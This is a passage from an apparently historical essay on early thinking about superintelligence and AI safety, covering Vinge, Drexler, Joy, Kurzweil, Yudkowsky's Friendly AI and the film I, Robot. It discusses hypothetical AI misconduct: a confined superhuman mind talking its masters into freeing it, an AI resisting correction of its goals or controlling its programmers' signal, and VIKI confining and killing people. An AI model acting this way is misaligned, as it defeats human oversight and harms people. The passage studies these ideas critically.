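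Fiction therefore contributed more here than it had to Wiener's work, since Vinge came across the problem while trying to write. He also had sources outside fiction. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress and not superhuman minds. Broderick (2012) complains that commentators use this anecdote to deny Vinge due credit. Good had published his idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vinge clearly remembered hearing of another of Good's ideas in the 1960s. Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that people who think about technical progress mostly arrive at the idea of the singularity independently.

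### The 1993 paper: four routes and a date

NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium at which Vinge presented his full argument, on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to bring it about, by one or more of four routes:

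- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human brain

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From this trend Vinge concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

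Vinge acknowledged that his forecast depended heavily on how far computers were from matching the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would need ten to forty years to match the brain's raw power. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of it. Another minority thought single neurons might do far more than people assumed, so the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, they would close the smaller gap in about 15 years (2007, just inside Vinge's range) and the larger one in about 50 (2042, well outside it).

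The thirty years ended in March 2023. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* records that Vinge died on 20 March 2024. His range of dates runs to 2030, which as of October 2026 has not yet passed. AI systems now outdo most people at many kinds of intellectual work, and their developers use them to help build the next ones, but people still direct that research. Observers disagree about whether this is the beginning of what Vinge described. His dates have held up better than Good's guess of 1978, and much better than one would expect of a forecast based on a hardware trend and a disputed estimate of the brain's computing power.

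He also got some details right. He thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He was less right that computer networks might wake up, though AI systems did learn from the text that people put on the internet.

Vinge also predicted that if the singularity was never going to happen, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The speed of individual processors did level off around 2005, but manufacturers kept adding power by running many processors side by side, which suited the neural networks that later dominated AI. He returned to the question in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", because he thought that anyone with a firm idea of the future should also work out how it might be wrong.

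### Why progress would run away

Vinge's next premise was that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection changes them, but people can simulate the results of an action in their heads before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought a machine that ran such simulations much faster than people do would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals.

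Like Good's argument, this assumes that improvements do not become too hard to find. Vinge wrote that there "seems no reason why" the process should not continue, but he gave a possible reason himself when he described a world without a singularity, where design work is too complex to automate. The analogy also works only where a simulation is accurate. A fast mind could prove theorems at its own speed, but it might still have to wait for patients to take a drug before learning whether the drug is safe.

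### Bans, confinement and rules

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", the work would go on. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The ban he had in mind came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

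A ban is more likely to succeed if governments can detect cheating. Vinge did not discuss detection, and in 1993 it was reasonable to imagine a small group building such a machine unnoticed. The most capable systems of 2026 are built in very large data centres, which are hard to hide. A ban would therefore be easier to police than it seemed in 1993, but governments would find it no easier to agree on one.

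Vinge considered and rejected two ways to make a superhuman machine safe, both of which he associated with Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular machines. Drexler had proposed that people keep such intelligences under rules or in physical confinement and examine their results before using them.

Vinge argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Sooner or later, he said, the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that led the masters to set it free.

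The example depends on the masters following advice they have not had time to check. The prisoner's speed gives it more time to think but no new information about the outside world, and it would have few ways to escape if the masters accepted only proofs or designs that people could verify. But careful checking wastes most of the machine's speed, so a rival who checked less would gain more from the same machine.

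Vinge's argument against Asimov-style rules rests on the same competition. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people would choose the unrestricted machine. Clarke, later that year, argued instead that the wording of the rules would fail. Vinge's argument is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders, or is rare and enormous. Competition can favour the safer machine when the harm falls on its owner, because few people would buy a faster softbot that sometimes deleted their only copy of a document.

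Vinge's conclusions about competition and control are also in tension. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, building one first is no advantage, so a government that accepted his argument would have no reason to race. His prediction of a race holds only if enough competitors doubt him or think a rival's uncontrolled machine would be worse than their own.

Vinge thought a singularity that people could neither prevent nor confine could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he was not sure it was the most frightening. Thinking of the many ways people treat animals, he suggested that superhuman minds might keep creatures of roughly human intelligence as components of larger systems, devoted to one task. His one source of comfort was a rule he remembered as Good's, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". He could not find where Good had written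 it, so he asked for help in his list of sources.

That list has thirty entries, nine of them fiction, including "Bookworm, Run!" and "True Names". Vinge cited most of these to illustrate a possibility, such as the ban in *Dune*. He also used novelists' experience as evidence, saying that science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the effects of the singularity, as "an opaque wall across the future". This is weak evidence, because writers may lose confidence in their extrapolations for many reasons, including seeing other writers do so.

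### Amplifying people instead

Vinge still thought people could influence how the singularity began. He recommended more attention to intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds. He thought this was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and that people could take part in the result. A friend in robotics told him that the future would stay intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence increased along with it, and that he intended to be one of those people.

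He suggested modest projects, including decision aids that people could guide as well as consult, art made jointly by people and computers, portable access to networks, and chess tournaments for teams of a person and a program. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played in a match between such teams in Spain in 1998. For some years these teams played better than programs alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less to add. Chess is a narrow case, but it suggests that amplification may be only a stage on the way to machines that no longer need the person.

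Vinge had hoped that amplification would offer "some clearly safer approaches" but admitted that he had not found any. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human one. He was sure only that these methods deserved consideration and might give people more options.

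*Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter, which brought the argument to readers outside aerospace. By spring 1994, *Science Fiction Eye* was mocking people who thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. The idea also spread by email, and in September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it with Vinge on the Extropians mailing list.

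### Drexler and Minsky

Drexler, whose work Vinge both admired and disputed, had come to the subject of superhuman intelligence through engineering. *Engines of Creation* is mainly about nanotechnology, building machines from individual molecules, which he expected AI to speed up. He distinguished "technical AI", which would design things, from "social AI", which would understand people, and thought technical AI could transform the world without social AI. Because electronic signals travel far faster than nerve signals, he expected an artificial engineer eventually to think about a million times faster than a human one. Vinge later used the same ratio for his prisoner.

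Drexler thought this power could free people from scarcity or let a government do without its citizens. He believed a country that abstained would still be in danger because others would continue, so he wanted cautious democracies to stay ahead and develop defences. In 1986 he co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote these ideas and to prevent harm from careless or malicious use of the new technologies. Vinge agreed with Drexler about competition but did not share his confidence in confinement. By 2018 Drexler had changed his view. In a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people should revise their ideas about superintelligent AI in light of the many AI systems that now existed.

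Minsky links these writers. He chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, advised the Foresight Institute, and wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he credited science fiction writers with the most successful predictions about technology. He had also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Clarke's novel names Minsky and Good as the scientists whose work in the 1980s made HAL possible.

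Minsky also wrote *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), which begins with how people cope with things they do not understand and later turns to the dangers of AI. He thought the greatest risk would come when people built programs that pursued goals and also made themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid working out what they themselves wanted. A small design mistake could then be enough for such a program to put its own goals ahead of theirs.

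Minsky illustrated this with Williamson's humanoids, Jones's Colossus, Clarke's HAL and Vinge's Mailman. He read the stories as cases of bad design rather than malice, at a time when few AI researchers discussed the problem in print. A standard AI textbook later credited him with another example, a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

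He does not seem to have turned the warning into research, and ten years later he sounded much less worried. In a 1994 *Scientific American* article, he asked whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered that they would, but that they would be our children. He expected people to gradually replace their brains and bodies with better ones. This resembles Vinge's hope for amplification, but without Vinge's doubts about what the successors would feel for those who stayed behind.

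### Bill Joy and the case for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a much larger public with his 20,000-word essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". It appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about technology. Markoff (2000) reported the essay in the *New York Times* as a break with an industry that was nearly always optimistic.

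Joy argued that a small group or even one person could misuse genetics, nanotechnology or robotics, because knowledge alone might be enough. Building a nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes large facilities and rare materials. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so unlike a bomb, an engineered disease or a tiny machine could keep spreading after its maker lost control of it. In robotics, he feared superintelligent machines that would compete with people for resources.

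He proposed "relinquishment", limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons. Scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could verify compliance. He told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial research this way.

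The precedent supports both Joy and Vinge. The United States gave up the weapons, and most countries later signed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union also signed it, but then secretly ran a very large programme.

Joy took much of his material from other technologists. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who welcomed superintelligent machines, says he helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose estimates Vinge had used, had also written about machines overtaking people. Joy's most notorious source was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign killed three people. Joy called his actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning about human dependence on machines. The Register (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's main concern was self-replication. Joy took at least one phrase from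 fiction, calling an engineered disease a "white plague", the title of a 1982 novel by Herbert. But he told Markoff that many people had dismissed the dangers as science fiction.

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid (2000) argued that Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, accidents, regulation and treaties had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Consumer boycotts were doing the same to genetically modified food. They also thought it was too early to fear robots, because robots could not learn in any significant way and would lack common sense for a long time.

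The argument about learning looks weak now, since learning is the basis of modern AI. Their historical point is better, although it partly supports Joy, since warnings like his led societies to restrain nuclear power. The point is less reassuring about a danger that spreads before anyone can organise a protest.

Kurzweil (2000) gave the most direct answer to relinquishment in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, but objected that nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards miniaturisation in countless separate projects, so there was no single programme to stop. A broad ban would also sacrifice medical treatments and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would continue with nanotechnology but give up machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment,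 as a proposed Foresight guideline recommended. Other self-copying machines would have to fetch the instructions for copying from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, since they also copy themselves and yet do little damage compared with the benefits of computers. He conceded that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more strongly to a lethal threat. This argument assumes that enough people would survive the first attack to respond. His narrower bans also depend on identifying exactly which feature of a technology is dangerous. For nanotechnology, he could name self-replication in the wild. For robots more intelligent than people, he asked who could say that they would remain reliably friendly, and he proposed no specific safeguard.

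## The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, 1996–2004

In July 2000, three months after Joy's essay appeared, the 20-year-old self-taught programmer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute aimed to build a superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Within a year, its main publication was a long book on how to build one without causing a disaster.

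### The Extropians and SL4

Yudkowsky came to the subject through the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Its contributors included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They read Vinge, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's forecasts about robots and a lot of free-market economics. Some had signed up to have their bodies frozen after death.

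Most Extropians expected advanced AI to benefit them by helping to end ageing and perhaps letting them copy their minds into computers. They disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive. When members of their mailing list debated the singularity with Vinge in 1998, Hanson doubted that each gain in intelligence would make the next one easier, and More expected economic and social institutions to slow the change.

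Yudkowsky later started his own mailing list, SL4. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of a scale on which he ranked people by how much future technology they could contemplate calmly. Samantha Atkins, Christian Rovner and Philip Sutton were among those who questioned him there. He recommended reading evolutionary psychology and novels by Vinge, Greg Egan, Terry Pratchett and Stanislaw Lem. He expected a single AI to improve its own design and become superintelligent within weeks or even hours, much faster than most Extropians assumed.

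### From speed to safety

In a 1998 post to the Extropians, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described how his interest began. He had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library, and on page 47 he read a sentence about the point at which the world "will pass beyond our understanding". He recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Vinge's sentence is part of an argument in a note printed alongside his collected stories, in which he described Campbell's rejection letter.

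A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it to the Extropians on 18 November as of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". The essay was meant to convince readers that minds smarter than human are utterly incomprehensible. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These two ideas do not fit together well, because if nobody can understand what such minds would do, nobody has much reason to expect that it would be good.

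In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky explained that he had once believed there was a correct morality and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and act on it. On that view, researchers only had to make the machine intelligent enough.

In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky (1998) offered "educated guesses" about life after the singularity, although two years earlier he had called such discussion futile. He based them on his own long design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies and resources needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. After founding it, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open-source software, and it might not need to start an AI industry first.

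In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky described his earlier belief as "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked". He made the mistake at 16 but found it so uncomfortable that he did not acknowledge it until he was 20. He turned 20 in September 1999, so he admitted the mistake within about a year of founding the institute. According to the 2008 essays, he began working on a machine's values only as a precaution, in case there was no correct morality for it to find, and this work gradually became the main project.

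Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how to build a superintelligence, but he still intended to build one. As late as 2004 he was describing what the institute would do once it had the money and the people. Burden et al. report that the institute later gave up trying to create advanced AI and concentrated on safety, but they could not establish when. They also report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which covers the essay, the plan and even the institute's first book on safety.

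In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research, objecting that Joy's "we" assumed a unity that humanity does not have. He argued that if some countries banned AI, cheaper computers would eventually bring it within reach of other countries, and finally of a lone hacker. He preferred to speed up the safest kind of AI so that it arrived first. This is reasonable advice for a group that has the safest design, but every group that believes its own design is the safest will also speed up, which leads to a race.

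### Goals and subgoals

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the time it can first make plans in the real world, however far it then advances. He deliberately assumed difficult conditions. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income halves the expected traffic to be safe, but an engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A designer of Friendly AI should likewise assume that the machine improves very quickly, that it can rewrite any part of itself, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes.

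The design depends on the difference between supergoals and subgoals. A supergoal is desirable in itself, whereas a subgoal is desirable only because the AI predicts it will lead to another goal. Suppose doing A is worth 23.75 to the AI and not doing it is worth 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the AI learns that E does not lead to A, E becomes worthless and the AI drops it.

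In this system, bad behaviour can come from a false belief or a badly chosen supergoal. A machine whose goal is a wet sponge, and which believes that fire makes sponges wet, will burn the sponge until it learns better. But if smooth traffic is a supergoal, the machine might run over pedestrians to speed up the cars, and no fact about traffic will correct it. Yudkowsky described such a machine as unaware that running people over is bad, not as fanatical. He therefore wanted smooth traffic to be a subgoal of Friendliness, so that the AI would pursue it only as far as it helped people.

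### Why a machine might not hit back

Yudkowsky thought that most predictions about AI failed because people attributed human motives to machines. He asked readers to imagine punching a young AI in the nose. A person would instinctively clench their fists. The AI might only note that something had hit its nose and decide not to stand there again. With more knowledge of people, it could work out that the punch was deliberate and that moving would not help, because the attacker would aim at its new position. It might then ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

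Hitting back would be a far from obvious solution for an AI. It injures a person, which the AI has no reason to want, and it helps only if the fear of being hit changes how attackers behave in future. People hit back without working this out because evolution gave their ancestors a reflex for it. Yudkowsky argued that such complicated instincts do not appear in a program by themselves. The same applies to resentment of one's masters, the motive in *R.U.R.*, which Wiener had also suggested with his comparison to slaves.

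The argument shows only that nobody should assume an AI has these motives. An AI might still decide to fight people if doing so served another goal. Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might also copy the idea of punching back from human literature. He treated this as a minor exception, but it matters more for today's systems, which learn largely from human writing, including stories about vengeful robots.

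### Goals as hypotheses

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine with three supergoals whose programmers want to remove one. If the machine lets them, its future self will work towards only two of its present supergoals instead of all three. Resisting therefore serves its present goals better, even if the programmers included the third goal by mistake.

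He proposed to solve this by making the AI treat its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, in the way that a map is a hypothesis about a territory. He compared three ways in which the AI might understand its task:

- It tries to achieve whatever is stored under the heading "Friendliness". It can then succeed by replacing the stored content with something easier.
- It tries to achieve a particular description of Friendliness. It will not cheat in this way, but it will resist any correction of the description.
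- It tries to achieve the real thing that the description approximates. It then has a reason to protect the target and also a reason to improve the description.

Yudkowsky called the last option "external reference semantics". What the programmers say becomes evidence about the target, and the AI can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that some action is Friendly. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds that match what it knows, and suppose that programmers usually comment correctly but sometimes say nothing:

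| What the programmers say | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 |
| "Unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 |

If the programmers say that the action is Friendly, the AI's confidence rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If they say that it is unfriendly, the AI becomes 99.9 per cent sure that it is, despite its initial opinion. Even silence raises the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly slightly, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up when something is wrong.

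The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask its programmers questions. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. An AI that cuts itself off from its programmers gives up its chance to correct the description.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mother and father. In the simplest version, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of its programmer and sees no reason to accept a correction, which would mean fewer copies. An AI told instead to satisfy the programmer plans to rewire his brain so that he is always satisfied. A better design accepts the correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. The best design asks first, because it reasons that a ten-second delay is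 a small loss compared with destroying the Midwest by mistake.

### Surviving self-modification

An AI that rewrites itself will judge each change by the goals it has at the time. If it wants to be Friendly, it should reject a change that would make it stop wanting this, since its future self would then do less good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later illustrated this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want anyone to die. But a murderer could refuse a pill that would make him gentle for the same reason, so self-modification preserves bad goals as reliably as good ones. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to have a fixed aim but be able to improve its description of that aim.

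He expected separate safety rules to fail because a self-improving AI would eventually rewrite all its code and would treat a rule that served none of its goals as a fault. Friendliness had to survive programming errors, damaged hardware and the programmers' mistakes about Friendliness. He described two further mechanisms for this. According to a summary of *Creating Friendly AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, "shaper/anchor semantics" would let the AI recover from errors in its supergoals, and "causal validity semantics" would let it recover from errors in the design of the whole goal system.

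The weak point is the connection to the outside target. The AI believes its programmers about Friendliness because they told it that they are reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular, but argued that a circular statement does no harm if it is true, and that the AI could test the programmers' other claims. But if it caught them in a deliberate lie, it might have to doubt everything they had taught it. He also warned that an AI could technically use probabilities and still treat some signal, such as a programmer's typed words, as correct by definition, which would give it a reason to control the signal. The book does not prove that any real program would avoid this mistake.

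### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Creating Friendly AI* dealt mostly with how an AI could learn what Friendliness is, and less with what the AI should learn. In 2004, Yudkowsky began his answer to the second question with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box A in the sense that he has chosen it, but he also wants box B in the sense that he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wish Fred's volition.

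He proposed that the first superintelligence should predict what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". It should act only where these predicted wishes agreed, and stop or call a programmer where it could not predict them. The result would be only a starting point, since humanity's predicted wishes might include replacing the whole procedure.

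The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something specific would also take less agreement than steering people towards one specific future, because imposing an improvement people don't want is harder to excuse than missing one.

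Yudkowsky discussed a conflict over infants. Strict libertarians might say that nobody may ever affect another person without consent. But a baby of six months does not yet want to become an adult. If a superintelligence simply gave the baby whatever its own mind would come to want, it might grow into something very powerful that was never human. Suppose that 95 per cent of people want babies to grow up human and 5 per cent hold to strict consent. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

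1. It predicts what each person would think with more knowledge and more time. Some libertarians might change their minds on learning how little a baby's mind contains. Some parents might decide that present-day upbringing wrongs children.
2. It leaves out motives that people would not want it to count, such as a parent's wish to own a child.
3. It compares how strong and consistent the remaining wishes are, as well as how many people share them.
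4. It asks how much each side's wish would rule out. A ban on affecting anyone without consent would rule out most human ways of living, so it would need very broad agreement.
5. If the wishes still conflict without a clear balance, it leaves the question open. If the 95 per cent still agree strongly, the libertarians lose.

Christian Rovner, who called himself a libertarian, objected that the majority would coerce people who only wanted power over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could start with a collective procedure and later choose individual rights, but could not do the reverse. If the programmers fixed individual rights from the start, nobody could revise the rules for how individuals affect each other or for who counts as an individual.

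This reply assumes that the collective procedure leaves its own decisions open to revision. Yudkowsky conceded that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation, and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. The excluded people could not easily reverse that either. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he pointed out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, partly because of interracial marriage. A judge would have to distinguish moral progress from catastrophe even though both might look horrifying.

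Yudkowsky said he had started thinking about volition when he read Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which software citizens live in a society where nobody can interfere with a citizen's mind without consent. A citizen who goes mad may therefore suffer for ages, because he can no longer agree to be helped. Yudkowsky copied out the passage about this in 2001 and added questions in brackets, such as how the society defined consent and why citizens had not authorised help in advance. He thought most of the book was wrong, but it gave him a problem that he worked on for years.

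He also mentioned Williamson's "With Folded Hands", but he thought a cruder mistake was more likely. Someone might train an AI to make people smile, and it would fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection was that the institute had no working system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contains no algorithm for predicting anyone's volition, and Yudkowsky wrote that it described what he wanted, not how to do it. Ben Goertzel, who ran research at the AI company Webmind and had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, thought a real theory would have to wait for experiments with simpler AIs. Yudkowsky answered that the first AI to improve itself might become uncontrollable before anyone could learn from its mistakes. That risk justifies thinking ahead, but it does not make untested designs reliable, and experiments on weaker systems could have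 exposed some errors safely.

Critics also found the definitions vague. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in 2003 that only an already superintelligent AI could determine what the book meant by Friendliness, and that the book set no rigorous standard for the AI's values until then. The later proposal did not specify how much agreement it required, a question Burden et al. raise. The institute defended some of this vagueness as deliberate, arguing that programmers who wrote down a precise list of moral principles would probably get some of them wrong. It made the same argument in its public campaign against Asimov's Laws in 2004. But even without an exact list of values, an AI needs an exact procedure for finding out what people want, and Yudkowsky had only a sketch of one. Two days after he drafted the 2004 essay, he decided that his rules for weighing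 agreement might not belong in the initial procedure.

The institute published both works itself, without peer review. Drexler, who wrote one of the endorsements printed in *Creating Friendly AI*, already shared many of its assumptions. Yudkowsky invited comments from academics but scorned official review boards of "elderly but distinguished scientists", because he thought they would enforce unworkable rules such as Asimov's. This was an argument against government regulation, not a reason to avoid academic journals.

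Yudkowsky required SL4 members to donate to the institute if they wanted to speculate on the list about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of speculation, and $1,000 bought a pass that lasted until the singularity. Members could still point out problems for free, but Yudkowsky decided which comments counted as speculation. He feared that arguing about politics would distract people from the technical work.

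Others thought the problem premature, since no AI of the time came close to human ability. Yudkowsky answered that an AI running a city's traffic would be responsible for a few million lives, while a superintelligence would affect billions. He concluded that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence should count for as much as the certainty of a traffic controller. His calculation shows that a small probability can be worth attention, but not that anyone could do useful work on the problem in 2001. Much of his work from that time did not last, because he imagined programmers building a goal system by hand, and later developers trained their systems on data. The example of the three supergoals lasted better, since it does not depend on how the AI acquired its goals.

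## The film I, Robot and the start of machine ethics, 2004–2010

Twentieth Century Fox released *I, Robot* on 16 July 2004, giving the Singularity Institute a chance to make its case to people who had never heard of it. The institute opened a website attacking Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to coincide with the release. In the same years, a few philosophers and computer scientists began to organise a field called "machine ethics", a term Waldrop had used in 1987. Both groups thought the Laws would not work, but they were concerned with very different kinds of machines.

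### A computer that reinterprets the First Law

The film takes its title, the Laws and some of its characters from Asimov's 1950 story collection, but its plot is mostly new. It began as an unrelated screenplay by Jeff Vintar and is credited only as "suggested" by Asimov's book. In Chicago in 2035, the company U.S. Robotics is about to sell a new household robot to millions of families. It builds the Laws into every robot and sends updates through a permanent link to its central computer, VIKI. Detective Del Spooner discovers that VIKI is using the link to make the robots confine people to their homes and attack anyone who resists.

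VIKI claims to be following the Laws. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. The First Law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction.
2. People fight wars and poison their planet, so a robot that leaves them in charge is letting them come to harm.
3. To protect humanity, robots may therefore take away people's freedom and kill some of them.

The third step does not follow from the wording of the First Law, which forbids a robot to injure any human being. VIKI has substituted humanity for the individual, as Asimov's own robots did when they arrived at the Zeroth Law. But the First Law invites this, because it forbids both causing harm and allowing it, without ranking one above the other. Years earlier, a robot had pulled Spooner out of a sinking car and left a 12-year-old girl to drown, because it put his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11. The Law gave the robot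 no way to choose between them, so it compared their odds. VIKI makes the same kind of calculation for billions of people.

Asimov's book ends with a quieter version of the same idea. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that manage the world economy arrange small setbacks for people who oppose them, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin is delighted that they are in control. The film's takeover is violent, so people notice it and fight back. They destroy VIKI with the help of Sonny, who finds VIKI's plan "heartless". Sonny is the film's most trustworthy robot and the only one designed to be free to disobey the Laws. The academic article *The three laws of robotics revisited* (2008) examined the film's interpretation of the Laws but did not address whether anyone could build such machines.

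### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Fox promoted the film with a website that pretended to sell a six-foot domestic robot that could wash dishes and manage its owner's finances, according to Salon's *Mean machines* (2004). The Singularity Institute had been planning its own site since at least May. Its call for helpers, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), said that Asimov's Laws represented a popular view of how to build moral AI. The institute wanted to continue Asimov's own tradition of exposing the Laws' flaws, so it did not present him as an opponent.

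In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Tyler Emerson (2004), the institute's executive director, called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people" on the dangers and promise of AI. He promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. Yudkowsky contributed an essay on why people needed Friendly AI.

Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, set out the case against the Laws in a 2004 essay. The science writer Alan Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, summarises four objections:

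- Any set of rules will contain conflicts and grey areas.
- Nobody has a straightforward way to turn a set of statements into a mind that follows them.
- A robot that does not understand why a rule exists may misapply it in a complicated situation.
- A robot that reprograms itself may change its rules in unexpected ways.

Clarke had made the first objection at length in 1993. The last is more distinctive of the institute and the most serious, because a rule that a machine can delete offers no lasting protection. Anissimov's alternative, according to Brown, was an AI that loves humanity. But VIKI also believes that it is acting for humanity's good, and Anissimov's own second objection still applies, since somebody has to turn the statement "love humanity" into a mind.

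There is little evidence that the site reached many people, whereas the film took about $350 million at the box office. Boing Boing (2004), a popular blog, and *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (2004), a story on the technology forum Slashdot, both announced the site on the day the film opened, printing a notice that Emerson had written himself. The Slashdot story drew 639 comments, but it also carried a review of the film, so many of the comments may have been about the film. Five years later, two robotics researchers still remembered the site as an attempt to correct what the public expected of robots.

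The campaign is one of the clearest cases of fiction leading safety advocates to act, because the institute said the film prompted it and timed it to the film's release. The institute's ideas predated the film, as Yudkowsky had already rejected separate safety rules in 2001.

### The 2005 symposium

The researchers who organised machine ethics started work before the film came out. In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test. An evaluator would compare descriptions of what a person and a machine did in the same dilemma, and the machine would pass unless the evaluator identified it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than the person. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, presented their first joint paper on machine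 ethics at a workshop in July 2004, and must have written it before the film opened.

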